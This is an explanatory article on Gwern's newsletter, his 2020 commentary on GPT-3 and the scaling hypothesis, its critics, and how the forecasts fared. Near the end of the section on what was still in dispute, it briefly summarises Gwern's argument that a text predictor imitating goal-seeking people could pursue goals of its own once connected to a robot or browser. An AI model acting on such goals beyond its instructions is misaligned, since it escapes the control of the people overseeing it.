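# The Gwern.net newsletter and its coverage of GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

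## What the newsletter was, and what GPT-3 showed

The Gwern.net newsletter was a monthly email of links, reviews and commentary by Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous author of gwern.net. It ran from December 2013 to June 2021. Most of it was unrelated to artificial intelligence, but the May 2020 issue contained a long commentary on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described a few days earlier. In it, Gwern argued for the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple neural networks become generally intelligent once developers make them large enough and train them on enough data.

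Gwern writes essays and keeps revising them, often for years. In *About This Website*, Gwern describes the ideal as "stable long-term essays which improve over time". The most-read pages have covered the stimulant modafinil, the Silk Road drug market, memorisation by spaced repetition and computer-generated anime faces. A site that changes by small edits is hard to follow, and the newsletter was partly meant to help readers keep up.

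### Origin, format and end

In February 2013 Gwern asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, whether they would subscribe to a monthly digest and what they would pay for it. Several people had suggested the idea, and one had offered to pay, which Gwern admitted would help with "my money woes". Gwern preferred a newsletter to a blog, saying that gwern.net had no natural place for a blog and that blog software wasted people's time. Gwern added that more people seemed to use email than RSS readers (programs that collect updates from websites), that each subscriber would keep a durable copy, and that readers were much more willing to pay for an email newsletter than for a blog.

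One reader offered $20 for a lifetime subscription. Gwern declined because he thought accepting would be dishonest when there was "a very high chance I would stop" or that the quality would fall. He also worried that compiling everything at the end of each month would become a burden. He never charged for the newsletter and relied on donations.

The first issue followed ten months later. The site's RSS feed listed every edit, however small. *December 2013 News* (Gwern, 2013) described the newsletter as a more readable version of that feed, plus some links Gwern had already shared elsewhere. Gwern had put the back issues online by *April 2014 News* (2014), so the site's archive goes back to 2013. Gwern dropped the RSS feed in favour of the newsletter in April 2019, according to the site's *Changelog*. Gwern also ended a series of update posts on LessWrong, explaining in *Recent updates to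 gwern.net (2017–2019)* that the newsletter and a subreddit had made them redundant.

*May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020) is an example of what subscribers received. It began with Gwern's own work that month: a prototype image generator for anime pictures, a dataset of 855,880 cropped anime figures and some changes to the website's code. The commentary on GPT-3 came next, followed by 38 entries of links under subject headings, two books (a translated mock-Homeric epic and a history of the Cultural Revolution, which Gwern reviewed at length) and a list of music, much of it by fans of Japanese video games and of *My Little Pony*.

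AI accounted for nine of the 38 link entries. Genetics had ten, and the rest covered statistics, politics, psychology, technology, economics and a few oddities such as the physics of falling toast. An entry usually gave a title and its authors. Seventeen also had a remark or quotation in brackets, and the others had at most a pointer to related reading. Some remarks were only a few words long, but others made an argument. For example, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that matching a well-known 2012 image classifier now took 44 times less compute. Gwern wrote beside their paper that the first prototype is never the best one and that researchers still "make huge mistakes with the simplest things". Gwern took the result as a measure of "hardware overhang", a state in which existing computers could run much more capable AI than anyone has tried to build.

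The newsletter's first issue had no heading for AI. A year later, in *December 2014 News* (2014), AI shared a heading with statistics and meta-science, and none of the six links under it was about machine learning. By May 2020, AI was the first subject listed and had a subsection on large models called "Matters of Scale".

The newsletter's readership was small but grew steadily. Gwern's half-yearly reviews in *Gwern.net Website Traffic* record 300 subscribers in mid-2014, 1,212 at the start of 2017 and 5,849 in July 2020. When the list passed 2,000 names in 2018, its mailing service, MailChimp, began charging about $30 a month, so Gwern moved to TinyLetter. In May 2020 the list reached TinyLetter's limit of 5,000 subscribers, and Gwern moved it to Substack.

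In the *Gwern.net Newsletter* feed on Substack, the May 2020 issue is dated 6 June 2020 and the last issue, for May 2021, is dated 11 June 2021. Neither the Substack nor the website version of the May 2020 issue is a faithful record of what subscribers could read in June 2020. The Substack entry now contains only a notice sending readers to the website, because of "extensive editing & expansion of the GPT-3 discussion". On the website, Gwern has since moved that discussion to its own page, and the issue's list of links now includes a paper from 2021.

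Gwern briefly explained in the site's traffic reviews why the emails stopped. In the review for the second half of 2021, Gwern attributed the silence to being "busy writing annotations & revamping the backend". The annotations are summaries that pop up over links on the site. Six months later, Gwern gave the reason as "perfectionism". The mailing list kept growing and had about 11,720 subscribers by July 2023, two years after the last email.

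Gwern kept making the monthly pages. The site's *newsletter/2022* directory lists one for every month of that year, and *May 2026 News* (Gwern, 2026) still opens with the usual line that the newsletter "is now out". But that page's description reads "links on TODO", and several of its headings have nothing under them. On 19 May 2026, the Substack feed had no issue later than May 2021. The main *newsletter* directory has folders for years up to 2029, so the existence of a page is no evidence that Gwern emailed it to anyone. The changelog, a barer list of new writing and site features, continued until at least November 2025.

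### Language models and the scaling laws of January 2020

A language model is a program that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

The estimates come from a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters. In pretraining, developers run the network over a large body of raw text. At each point, the training software compares the network's prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is always the next token.

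Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one quarter, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the model was certain and right, the loss is zero. Researchers report the average over many tokens. For real text, the average can never fall to zero, because no person or model could always know the next word.

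Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Models like GPT-3 need roughly six operations per parameter per token of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Doubling either the number of parameters or the amount of text therefore doubles the compute.

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which they measured how loss depends on these quantities. They trained many models of the same design, the transformer, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary), on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law. For parameters the relation was

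L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The formula holds when text and training time are plentiful enough not to be the bottleneck. Similar formulas held for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute spent in the most efficient way, with an exponent of about 0.050.

The exponents are small, so large increases in scale reduce the loss only modestly. Ten times the parameters cut the loss by about 16 percent, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11 percent. The result was striking for its regularity. The compute trend held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the details of the design hardly mattered. A network of 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer one with a similar number of parameters. A laboratory could thus train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate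 the loss of a much larger model before training it.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and use less than twice as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind revised that advice and recommended increasing both in equal proportion. Kaplan's team also found that their formulas conflicted at roughly a trillion parameters, where the predicted loss fell below what the available text could support. They concluded that the laws must break down by then, though they put a wide margin of error on the figure.

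Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict text. They had not shown that a lower loss makes a model more useful or more intelligent. GPT-3 provided the first large piece of evidence on how far other abilities come with better prediction.

### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues, also at OpenAI, described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published on 28 May 2020. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, the company's model from the year before, but it had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times GPT-2's 1.5 billion. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with books and Wikipedia making up much of the rest. Training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. The team also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to see what size alone contributed.

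At the time, researchers usually pretrained a model and then trained it further on thousands of labelled examples for each task. Brown and colleagues skipped the second step. They put a description of the task and some worked examples, typically between ten and a hundred, in the prompt and let the model continue the text, without changing its parameters. A prompt for translation might list some English sentences with their French versions and end with an untranslated English sentence. This is called few-shot learning. Gwern calls it meta-learning because, in his view, the network has learned during pretraining how to learn from its prompt.

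On some tests the method beat specially trained systems. GPT-3 correctly supplied the missing last word of a passage 86.4 percent of the time on a test called LAMBADA, where the previous best was 68 percent. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 71.2 percent from memory alone, ahead of a specially trained system that could search for answers. It lagged on other tests, including SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, where it scored 71.8 and the best specially trained model scored 89.0. On one of those tasks, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance.

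The comparison across model sizes mattered more for the scaling argument than any single score. Loss kept falling for another two orders of magnitude of compute, almost exactly as the earlier power law predicted. Average accuracy on 42 benchmarks also rose with size, and rose faster when the prompt contained examples, which suggests that larger models make better use of them. Gwern illustrated the May 2020 issue with the chart of those averages.

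Individual abilities could improve much more suddenly than the averages. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80 percent of the time. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and scored below 10 percent on nearly all harder arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit addition problems and found fewer than 1 percent of them, so memorising those exact sums cannot explain much of GPT-3's success. But GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right, which suggests it had not fully learned the procedure.

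Brown and colleagues also reported other weaknesses. The model repeated itself and contradicted itself over long passages. A bug had left some test questions in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much, but they judged the effect on most scores to be small. They could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or only recognised tasks from its training. Examples would help in either case, so the improvement they bring does not show which explanation is right.

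Few people outside OpenAI could try the model when the paper appeared. By Gwern's account, deep-learning researchers "almost completely ignored" it until June 2020, when OpenAI began letting outsiders use GPT-3 over the internet and surprising samples started to circulate. The newsletter with Gwern's commentary had gone out before that, nine days after the paper.

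## The case for scaling in the May 2020 issue, and the case against it

Gwern's newsletter commentary on GPT-3 is now a separate essay on the site. Gwern (2020) told subscribers in *July 2020 News* that he had "considerably expanded" it, and he listed it first among the year's writings in the annual issue, *2020 News*.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* contains several dates that show how long Gwern kept revising it. A remark about rival models is dated 26 October 2020, a footnote is from December 2020, and an editor's note in square brackets is from 19 October 2025. The appendix, "It From Byte", discusses SayCan, a robot-control system from 2022, so Gwern cannot have written it before then. Even the opening summary is later than the email, because it mentions the public's reaction to trying GPT-3, which came after 6 June. Undated passages may come from the email or from the months that followed,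 so a quotation from the essay is weak evidence of what subscribers first read.

### From predicting text to general intelligence

Gwern had not expected GPT-3 to work so well. Earlier large models, the biggest with 17 billion parameters, had made him think that the gains from scaling were starting to fade. He thought further growth might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its loss was still falling as forecast. It could also learn tasks from examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to.

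Gwern took these results as support for what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, such as the transformer, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. He compares this with the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

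To explain why he thinks predicting text should lead to intelligence, Gwern follows a model through its training and measures its loss in bits per character. His figures are illustrative and come from watching small networks learn to predict text one character at a time.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; every character is a random guess |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
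| 3–4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Human-level prediction |

The early gains are large and easy, but later ones are small because the remaining mistakes are rare. In one of Gwern's examples, a woman called Janelle ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that picks "he" or "she" at random adds one bit of error over the 73-character sentence, or about 0.014 bits per character. Forgetting whether someone in a story is alive or dead adds far less. Yet avoiding such mistakes takes knowledge of people, causes and events, so Gwern concludes that a model needs the most understanding to remove the last fractions of a bit of error. He compares these to the few decisions in a lifetime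 that can put a person in prison.

This is a good argument that a perfect predictor would have to understand a lot. It does not show that training will ever produce one, and Gwern knew that. He calls the thesis "logically impeccable" but says it never convinced him and felt too much like a magic trick. Theorists already had algorithms that would solve AI on impossibly large computers, and this might have been another. Training might need more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts and style without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it had made progress in practice.

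Gwern also suggests why large networks generalise instead of memorising. He argues that a large network contains a vast number of smaller sub-models. Many of them fit accidents of the data, but their errors average out, which leaves a preference for simple solutions. With little data, the simplest way to handle addition is to store the answers. With enough examples, a sub-model that actually adds becomes simpler than the stored list. He thinks that learning from a prompt arises in the same way, when a general method for picking up tasks becomes simpler than a separate method for each.

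Some experiments fit this account. Gwern cites game-playing agents that memorised their levels when trained on hundreds of them but began to cope with unseen levels when trained on thousands. GPT-3's failures at longer sums are harder to interpret. Gwern blames many of them on tokenisation, which splits numbers into irregular chunks, and notes that adding commas markedly improved its five-digit sums. This suggests that the tests understated GPT-3's ability, but it does not show that the sub-model explanation is right.

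### Checking the loss extrapolation

Gwern's forecast of future losses uses a curve that Brown and colleagues had fitted to their results:

L(C) = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. For a thousand times as much compute, it gives 1.24, which is 28 percent lower.

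Gwern compared the 1.73 with 3.3 for GPT-2 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved the loss, but the two numbers are in different units. He got 3.3 bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as uncertain.) The 1.73 is in nats, which use the natural logarithm, because Kaplan and colleagues give their losses in nats and Brown and colleagues present GPT-3 as a continuation of Kaplan's curve. In nats, GPT-2's loss is ln 10, or 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is about 25 percent.

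Even the 25 percent figure is rough, because OpenAI tested the two models on different text. A cleaner comparison uses a 1.3-billion-parameter model, close to GPT-2 in size, that Brown and colleagues trained on the same text as GPT-3. Training it took about 27 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.19. GPT-3's loss is 21 percent lower.

The correction helps Gwern's argument. He asked what another fall of 30 percent might bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from a fall of 50 percent. If GPT-3's gains came from a fall of only 21 to 25 percent, a thousandfold increase in compute could be expected to bring a step at least as large as the last one.

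Gwern's estimate for human-level prediction is much shakier, and he calls the extrapolation irresponsible himself. In a footnote, he assumed that GPT-3's loss was twice a human's, which sets the target at 0.86, and solved the formula for compute, getting 2.2 million times what GPT-3 used. If the compute of the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, one would reach that level in 2027, which he took as a good reason to expect the doubling to stop. He also estimated that falling costs would bring the price of such a run down to about $1 billion by 2038.

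The algebra is right, but the assumption that human loss is half of GPT-3's is doubtful. Gwern based "twice" on tests that report perplexity. On LAMBADA, for example, GPT-3's perplexity was 3.0 with no examples in the prompt, while OpenAI had put human perplexity at between 1 and 2 without giving a source. Halving the perplexity subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, from the loss rather than halving it, which would put the human level at 1.04. The formula reaches that loss at about 42,000 times GPT-3's compute, roughly a fiftieth of Gwern's figure.

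Elsewhere in the essay, Gwern puts human performance at 0.7 bits per character, which leads to yet another answer. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits per token, and a token covers about four characters of English, so GPT-3's loss was about 0.6 bits per character. This does not prove that GPT-3 predicted better than people, because the texts differ and it is hard to turn people's guesses into probabilities. But it is enough reason to give the 2.2 million figure almost no weight.

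The curve may also not hold far enough to support Gwern's extrapolations. Kaplan and colleagues expected it to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Both extrapolations go far past that point, even allowing for the wide margin of error.

### The sceptics' case

nostalgebraist, an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, was one of the sharpest critics. In *GPT-3*, a post subtitled "a disappointing paper", nostalgebraist (2020) argued that GPT-3 was only a bigger GPT-2. GPT-2 had shown that making a transformer much larger produces surprising results. Several groups had since built larger ones, and nostalgebraist thought that building another taught the field little.

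The main complaint was about few-shot learning. On SuperGLUE, one example in the prompt helped, but adding more made little difference, which is odd if the model is learning as it reads. The arithmetic tests, in which Brown and colleagues put 50 solved sums in the prompt, were no clearer. nostalgebraist asked what the model could learn from the fiftieth sum that it had not learned from the first 49. It should not need the examples if it already knows addition. If it can work out any unfamiliar rule from examples, it would be a general reasoner, which would be remarkable, but Brown and colleagues had not set out to show that.

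In the discussion under the post, nostalgebraist added that the smooth average across benchmarks hid large differences between tasks. On many tasks, few-shot scores had nearly stopped rising by 175 billion parameters and were still well below those of specially trained models. Another commenter replied that some scores had been flat for the smaller models and then jumped, so a flat stretch did not prove that progress was over. Most of those jumps looked like noise to nostalgebraist. The charts covered only eight models, each measured once, which was too little data to show who was right.

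Some researchers also questioned what the benchmarks measured. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a LessWrong post, projected the scores of larger models, with a warning that the scaling laws for loss do not give those scores directly. A researcher in natural language processing (NLP) replied that human scores on tests such as SuperGLUE are low partly because people disagree about ambiguous questions. A model can therefore match the human score without understanding language as well as a person. The researcher also pointed out that even an ideal language model might do badly at a task, because it predicts the likeliest continuation, which need not be the correct answer. This is a gap in Gwern's argument, since a model could have the knowledge and still not use it to answer a question.

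Gwern agreed that the standard benchmarks missed much of what was interesting. He urged people to read GPT-3's writing instead, and thought the important question was whether there was any way the approach might work. For nostalgebraist, too, one of the most striking results was an informal test, in which GPT-3 used invented words correctly in all six attempts. They disagreed over whether scale brings new kinds of ability or only makes existing ones more reliable. *larger language models may disappoint you* (nostalgebraist, 2021) predicted that future models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. It expected them to remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, which later models have not borne out.

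In a later review of the 2020 post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it but withdrew some claims. nostalgebraist wrote that it was "just wrong" to call the paper almost the least interesting one imaginable on transformers, and that learning what happens at that scale had been valuable. nostalgebraist had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and was surprised when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3.

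In his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled the "disappointing paper" view as the consensus at the time. That overstates its support, at least on LessWrong, where, according to nostalgebraist, the post drew very critical comments and many readers rejected its main point.

### DeepMind and the weak scaling hypothesis

Gwern contrasts OpenAI's approach with a "weak scaling hypothesis", which he attributes to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. On this view, general intelligence needs the right algorithms, which researchers have to find one at a time, as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. Researchers can then scale up each module. Gwern cites DeepMind's interest in neuroscience and its Agent57, a game-playing system that combined many techniques.

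This description of DeepMind is too simple. In a footnote, Gwern attributes the view particularly to Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, and excepts Shane Legg, another founder, who had long expected growing compute to drive progress. Gwern also quotes DeepMind's Matthew Botvinick, who said of learning to learn that under the right training "you can't avoid this happening", whatever the architecture. In the May 2021 newsletter, Gwern linked to *Reward is enough*, in which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind argued that reward alone could produce memory, exploration and reasoning. That argument does not fit a plan to build a brain in pieces, though it came a year after GPT-3 and may reflect a change of mind.

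The weak hypothesis is a serious position because GPT-3 had two problems that predicting more text might never fix. It could use only a limited stretch of text at a time, and it learned nothing lasting from its conversations. Gwern accepted that the short context severely limited GPT-3. The future system he imagined had a much larger network at its core, but it also had supervised training and an agent that learned to plan. The strong and weak hypotheses differ mostly over how many new ideas researchers still need and how much they can leave to scale.

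### What the experts' failure proved

Gwern is harshest in his essay on AI researchers. Most had not foreseen GPT-3, and he thinks they had no coherent model of how progress happens and did not learn from failed predictions. He concludes that their reassurances about AI risk are meaningless, because they would say the same things publicly whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. He compares their tone to that of officials early in the coronavirus pandemic and of a 1940 *Scientific American* article telling readers not to worry about atomic bombs.

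The logic is sound if the premise is true. A statement is evidence only if people are more likely to make it in one case than in the other. Suppose experts would reassure the public nine times out of ten if scaling were a dead end and six times out of ten if it were not. Their reassurance would then be evidence for a dead end, by a ratio of three to two. If they were equally likely to reassure the public in both cases, their reassurance would not be evidence for either.

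But the experts' failure to predict GPT-3 shows only that they were poor forecasters, which is a reason to give their opinions less weight but not to ignore them. It does not show that they would say the same thing whatever the truth, and some of them did respond to the evidence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, recalled that the GPT-3 paper made him see computing power, not algorithms, as the main limit on progress. He was not a typical sceptic, but Gwern's claim was about AI researchers in general.

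Supporters of scaling, including Gwern himself, also fall short of his standard. He complained in December 2020 that almost no researcher would say which abilities a model with a trillion parameters would have. But his own essay answers "I don't know" to the question of what larger models would learn, and he says he knows of nobody who predicted GPT-3's success quantitatively. He does credit a few people with seeing the broad trend, above all the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast in 1998 that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. That forecast is impressive, but it was about hardware, and it is easy to pick out the successful forecasters afterwards.

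So Gwern had good reason to distrust the experts' confident reassurance. That alone isn't a reason to think AI is dangerous, because a reader who discards the experts' opinions must still judge the danger from the other evidence.

### What was still in dispute

Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters were both possible and useful. From a look at the charts, he expected models to solve WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. Critics could accept that the loss would keep falling as models grew and still doubt that this would achieve much.

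Gwern argued that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction, not money, and he thought an arms race unlikely. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million and thought $10 million to $100 million might pay for trillions of parameters, which Google could easily afford. On 26 October 2020 he noted that no new model had passed even the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, leaving aside mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each input. But other laboratories had had only five months to plan and train a rival, so the lack of larger models was weak evidence about what they believed.

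As evidence that scale could work beyond text, Gwern pointed to progress in images, music and games, and to a robot hand trained in millions of varied simulations. But real-world robots have no equivalent of the internet's vast record of human reasoning or the endless practice that games provide. Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would lead to systems trained on text, video and robotics together, with an agent that could plan and write code. In a note from October 2025, he answered, "Roughly, yes."

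The later appendix, unlike the main essay, explains how a text predictor could become dangerous. Gwern argues there that a model trained on human writing learns to imitate people who pursue goals, and can then pursue goals itself when someone connects it to a robot or a web browser. In the July 2020 issue, he was more concerned with how governments would respond. They had failed to contain a pandemic after decades of specific warnings, and he expected them to do worse with AI, which was harder to understand and might move faster.

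## What later issues reported, and how the predictions turned out

Gwern sent twelve more issues after the GPT-3 commentary. They record what he noticed more than they argue a case, but they cover the year in which other laboratories built models as large as GPT-3. Later results have considerably changed most of the disputes from May 2020.

Gwern looked back on those disputes in May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and made forecasts for the next two years. He has since graded many of these forecasts himself in bracketed notes, some dated 2025, so the grades deserve some caution. The page also links to a third-party evaluation from October 2024.

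### Continued gains and the shortage of text

*September 2020 News* (2020) linked to MMLU, a new test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, some at professional level. GPT-3 scored 44 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and Gwern rounded its score up to "almost 50%". A DeepMind model reached 68 percent in 2022, a score that professional forecasters had thought extremely unlikely by then. GPT-4 reached 86 percent a year later, close to the 90 percent or so expected of experts in each subject.

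But the DeepMind model, Chinchilla, had only 70 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. In 2020 and 2021, people had expected larger models. The September issue also linked to Microsoft software that could train a model with a trillion parameters, and in the April 2021 issue Gwern quoted Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who expected models with more than 100 trillion by 2023.

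In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind explained the discrepancy. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that the best mix for a given amount of compute was about 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had been trained on 1.7. To check this, they trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Hoffmann's team thought Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because they had not adjusted the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters) to the length of each training run.

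They also fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. For GPT-3, the parameter term is about 0.06 and the text term about 0.25. (The formula's total loss applies to DeepMind's text, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 1.73.) According to the formula, an infinitely large model trained on the same text would have had a loss only 0.06 lower than GPT-3's. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that the published fit was faulty. Their corrected constants reduce the text term to about 0.13, which is still twice the parameter term.

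This undercut Gwern's call for models with trillions of parameters, which he had thought $10 million to $100 million might pay for. If GPT-3 cost $5 million, training a trillion-parameter model on the same 300 billion tokens would have cost about $30 million, within his range. With 20 tokens per parameter, the same model needs 20 trillion tokens and nearly 400 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $2 billion at 2020 prices. The scaling hypothesis still held, because loss fell smoothly as compute grew, but developers had been dividing that compute poorly between parameters and tokens.

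Gwern accepted the new result at once. In the 2022 review he predicted that no later dense transformer would be larger than PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The prediction looks right as far as anyone can check. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters, but the leading developers no longer publish the sizes of their models.

His forecast for WinoGrande, the common-sense test, was too cautious. He had expected models to solve it by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. PaLM scored 85 percent with a twentieth as many parameters, and GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent. People score about 94 percent.

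In February 2021 Gwern linked to *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, in which Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI compared models that learned to write Python code from scratch with models that had first trained on ordinary text. When code was scarce, pretraining on text had the same effect as adding more code to the training data. The equivalent amount of code grew with model size, N, roughly as N^0.38, so a model ten times larger got about 2.4 times as much benefit. Gwern called the result a warning to any company that relied on owning private data, since a large enough general model might need very little of it.

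Another February link concerned the dispute over few-shot learning. Reynolds and McDonell had found that a better prompt with no examples could beat OpenAI's original ten-example prompt at translating French into English. Gwern thought this illustrated his maxim that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", since a model may score badly only because the prompt is bad. The result also supports nostalgebraist's suspicion that GPT-3 was not learning much from the examples. If it could already translate, the examples mainly served to indicate the task.

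The last issue, *May 2021 Gwern.net Newsletter* (Gwern, 2021), reported a "new scaling effect" called grokking. Power and colleagues at OpenAI had trained small networks on tables of made-up arithmetic. The networks soon memorised the entries they had seen but failed on the rest. When training continued for up to a thousand times longer, they suddenly got the unseen entries right. Gwern's account of generalisation would predict this, since it holds that a rule eventually replaces a memorised list. Grokking shows that such a switch can happen, but it leaves open whether it happened in GPT-3, because these tiny networks saw the same few examples thousands of times, whereas GPT-3 saw most of its text about once.

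### The other laboratories

Gwern had argued in 2020 that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction, not money. *June 2020 News* (2020) gave some support for the point about money, reporting that OpenAI had spent about $51 million in 2018 and DeepMind about $700 million. The rivals did stay behind for several months. The two large translation models in *October 2020 News* (2020), from Google and Facebook, had 13 and 15 billion parameters, and a Chinese language model in the December issue had 2.6 billion.

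In *November 2020 News* (2020), Gwern was already quoting Google engineers who described the competition in language understanding as "a modern-day Space Race", with organisations building giant machines and giant models. The April 2021 issue, which he sent on 3 June, listed several models that matched or passed GPT-3's parameter count. He wrote "Who knew Naver was even trying?" about the South Korean internet company, which had surprised him completely.

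| Model | Parameters | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | Dense; 300 billion tokens of training text |
| HyperCLOVA (Naver) | 204 billion | Apparently dense; Naver had not announced its compute or test scores |
| PanGu-α (Huawei) | 200 billion | Dense, but trained on only about 43 billion tokens |
| LaMDA (Google) | Around 100 billion | Dense, and built for conversation |
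| Wudao (Beijing Academy of AI) | 1.75 trillion | Mixture-of-experts, handling images as well as text |

Parameter counts are a poor way to rank these models. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on about a seventh as much text. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 5 × 10²² operations, a sixth of GPT-3's. Gwern called PanGu-α a partial replication.

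Wudao's parameter count is misleading for a different reason. Wudao is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few sub-networks, called "experts", and the rest are not used for that token. Gwern had explained the problem in June 2020, when Google announced GShard, a translation system with 600 billion parameters. He thought GShard was more like thousands of small, overlapping models pasted together, and comparable to an ordinary model with perhaps 60 billion. Dividing Wudao's count by ten as well would make it about as large as GPT-3, but this is only an illustration, because the right ratio depends on the model's design.

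Gwern initially had a low opinion of mixture-of-experts models but later revised it. In January 2021 he wrote that a Google model with 1.57 trillion parameters had begun to show the approach's limits. By 2022 he thought the approach might finally become useful for models with many different tasks. In a later note he says that the best such models of 2025 use many small experts around a shared core and hardly resemble those of 2021. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token.

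The expectation that an arms race was unlikely failed within about a year, if one counts attempts to copy GPT-3. It failed more thoroughly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its rivals hurried to release their own chatbots. In May 2022, Gwern had predicted that the largest companies would be "too terrified of PR" to give the public direct access to their models. He expected them to use the models behind the scenes, for instance to rank search results, while start-ups built the striking applications. He calls this his most important wrong prediction.

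He does not feel bad about it, because he thinks such "Sputnik moments" are impossible to predict. That is fair about the date, and by his account even people inside OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT's popularity. But his own forecast gave reason to doubt the companies' restraint, because once start-ups released impressive products to the public, the large companies would eventually have to choose between embarrassment and losing customers.

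In March 2021 Gwern also asked which major new ideas in AI had come from purely Chinese laboratories, and in 2022 he judged China "overrated probably". But he was struck by how quickly Chinese teams copied others, and called Alibaba's reproduction of an OpenAI image generator "shockingly fast". His forecast now looks wrong for open models, where Chinese developers lead.

### Images, games and robots

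Evidence that scaling worked beyond text came quickly. In June 2020 Gwern described an OpenAI model, essentially GPT-2 trained to predict the next pixel of a small image, that nearly matched more specialised methods. In October he linked to a study by Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, that found smooth scaling in images, video, mathematics and combinations of text and images. He commented that GPT-3 was "not a fluke nor language-specific".

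The January 2021 issue gave most space to two OpenAI systems. DALL·E was a smaller version of GPT-3, with about 12 billion parameters, that continued a written description with tokens representing an image. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to match each image with its caption. It could then classify pictures into categories it hadn't been trained on by choosing the written label that fitted best. Gwern reported that users were constantly finding new uses for CLIP, such as searching image collections and steering other image generators.

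CLIP might also classify a picture of an apple as an iPod if someone stuck a label reading "iPod" on the apple. In the March issue, Gwern argued that this hardly counted as an attack, since a caption could well mention the label and a more explicit prompt could fix the error. He conceded that CLIP was still vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

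The April issue reported a result for MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. Its score in *Ms. Pac-Man* rose smoothly as training data grew from about ten million to ten billion samples, and the gains were as predictable as those in language. The score rose with the logarithm of the data, so each equal gain required multiplying the data by the same factor.

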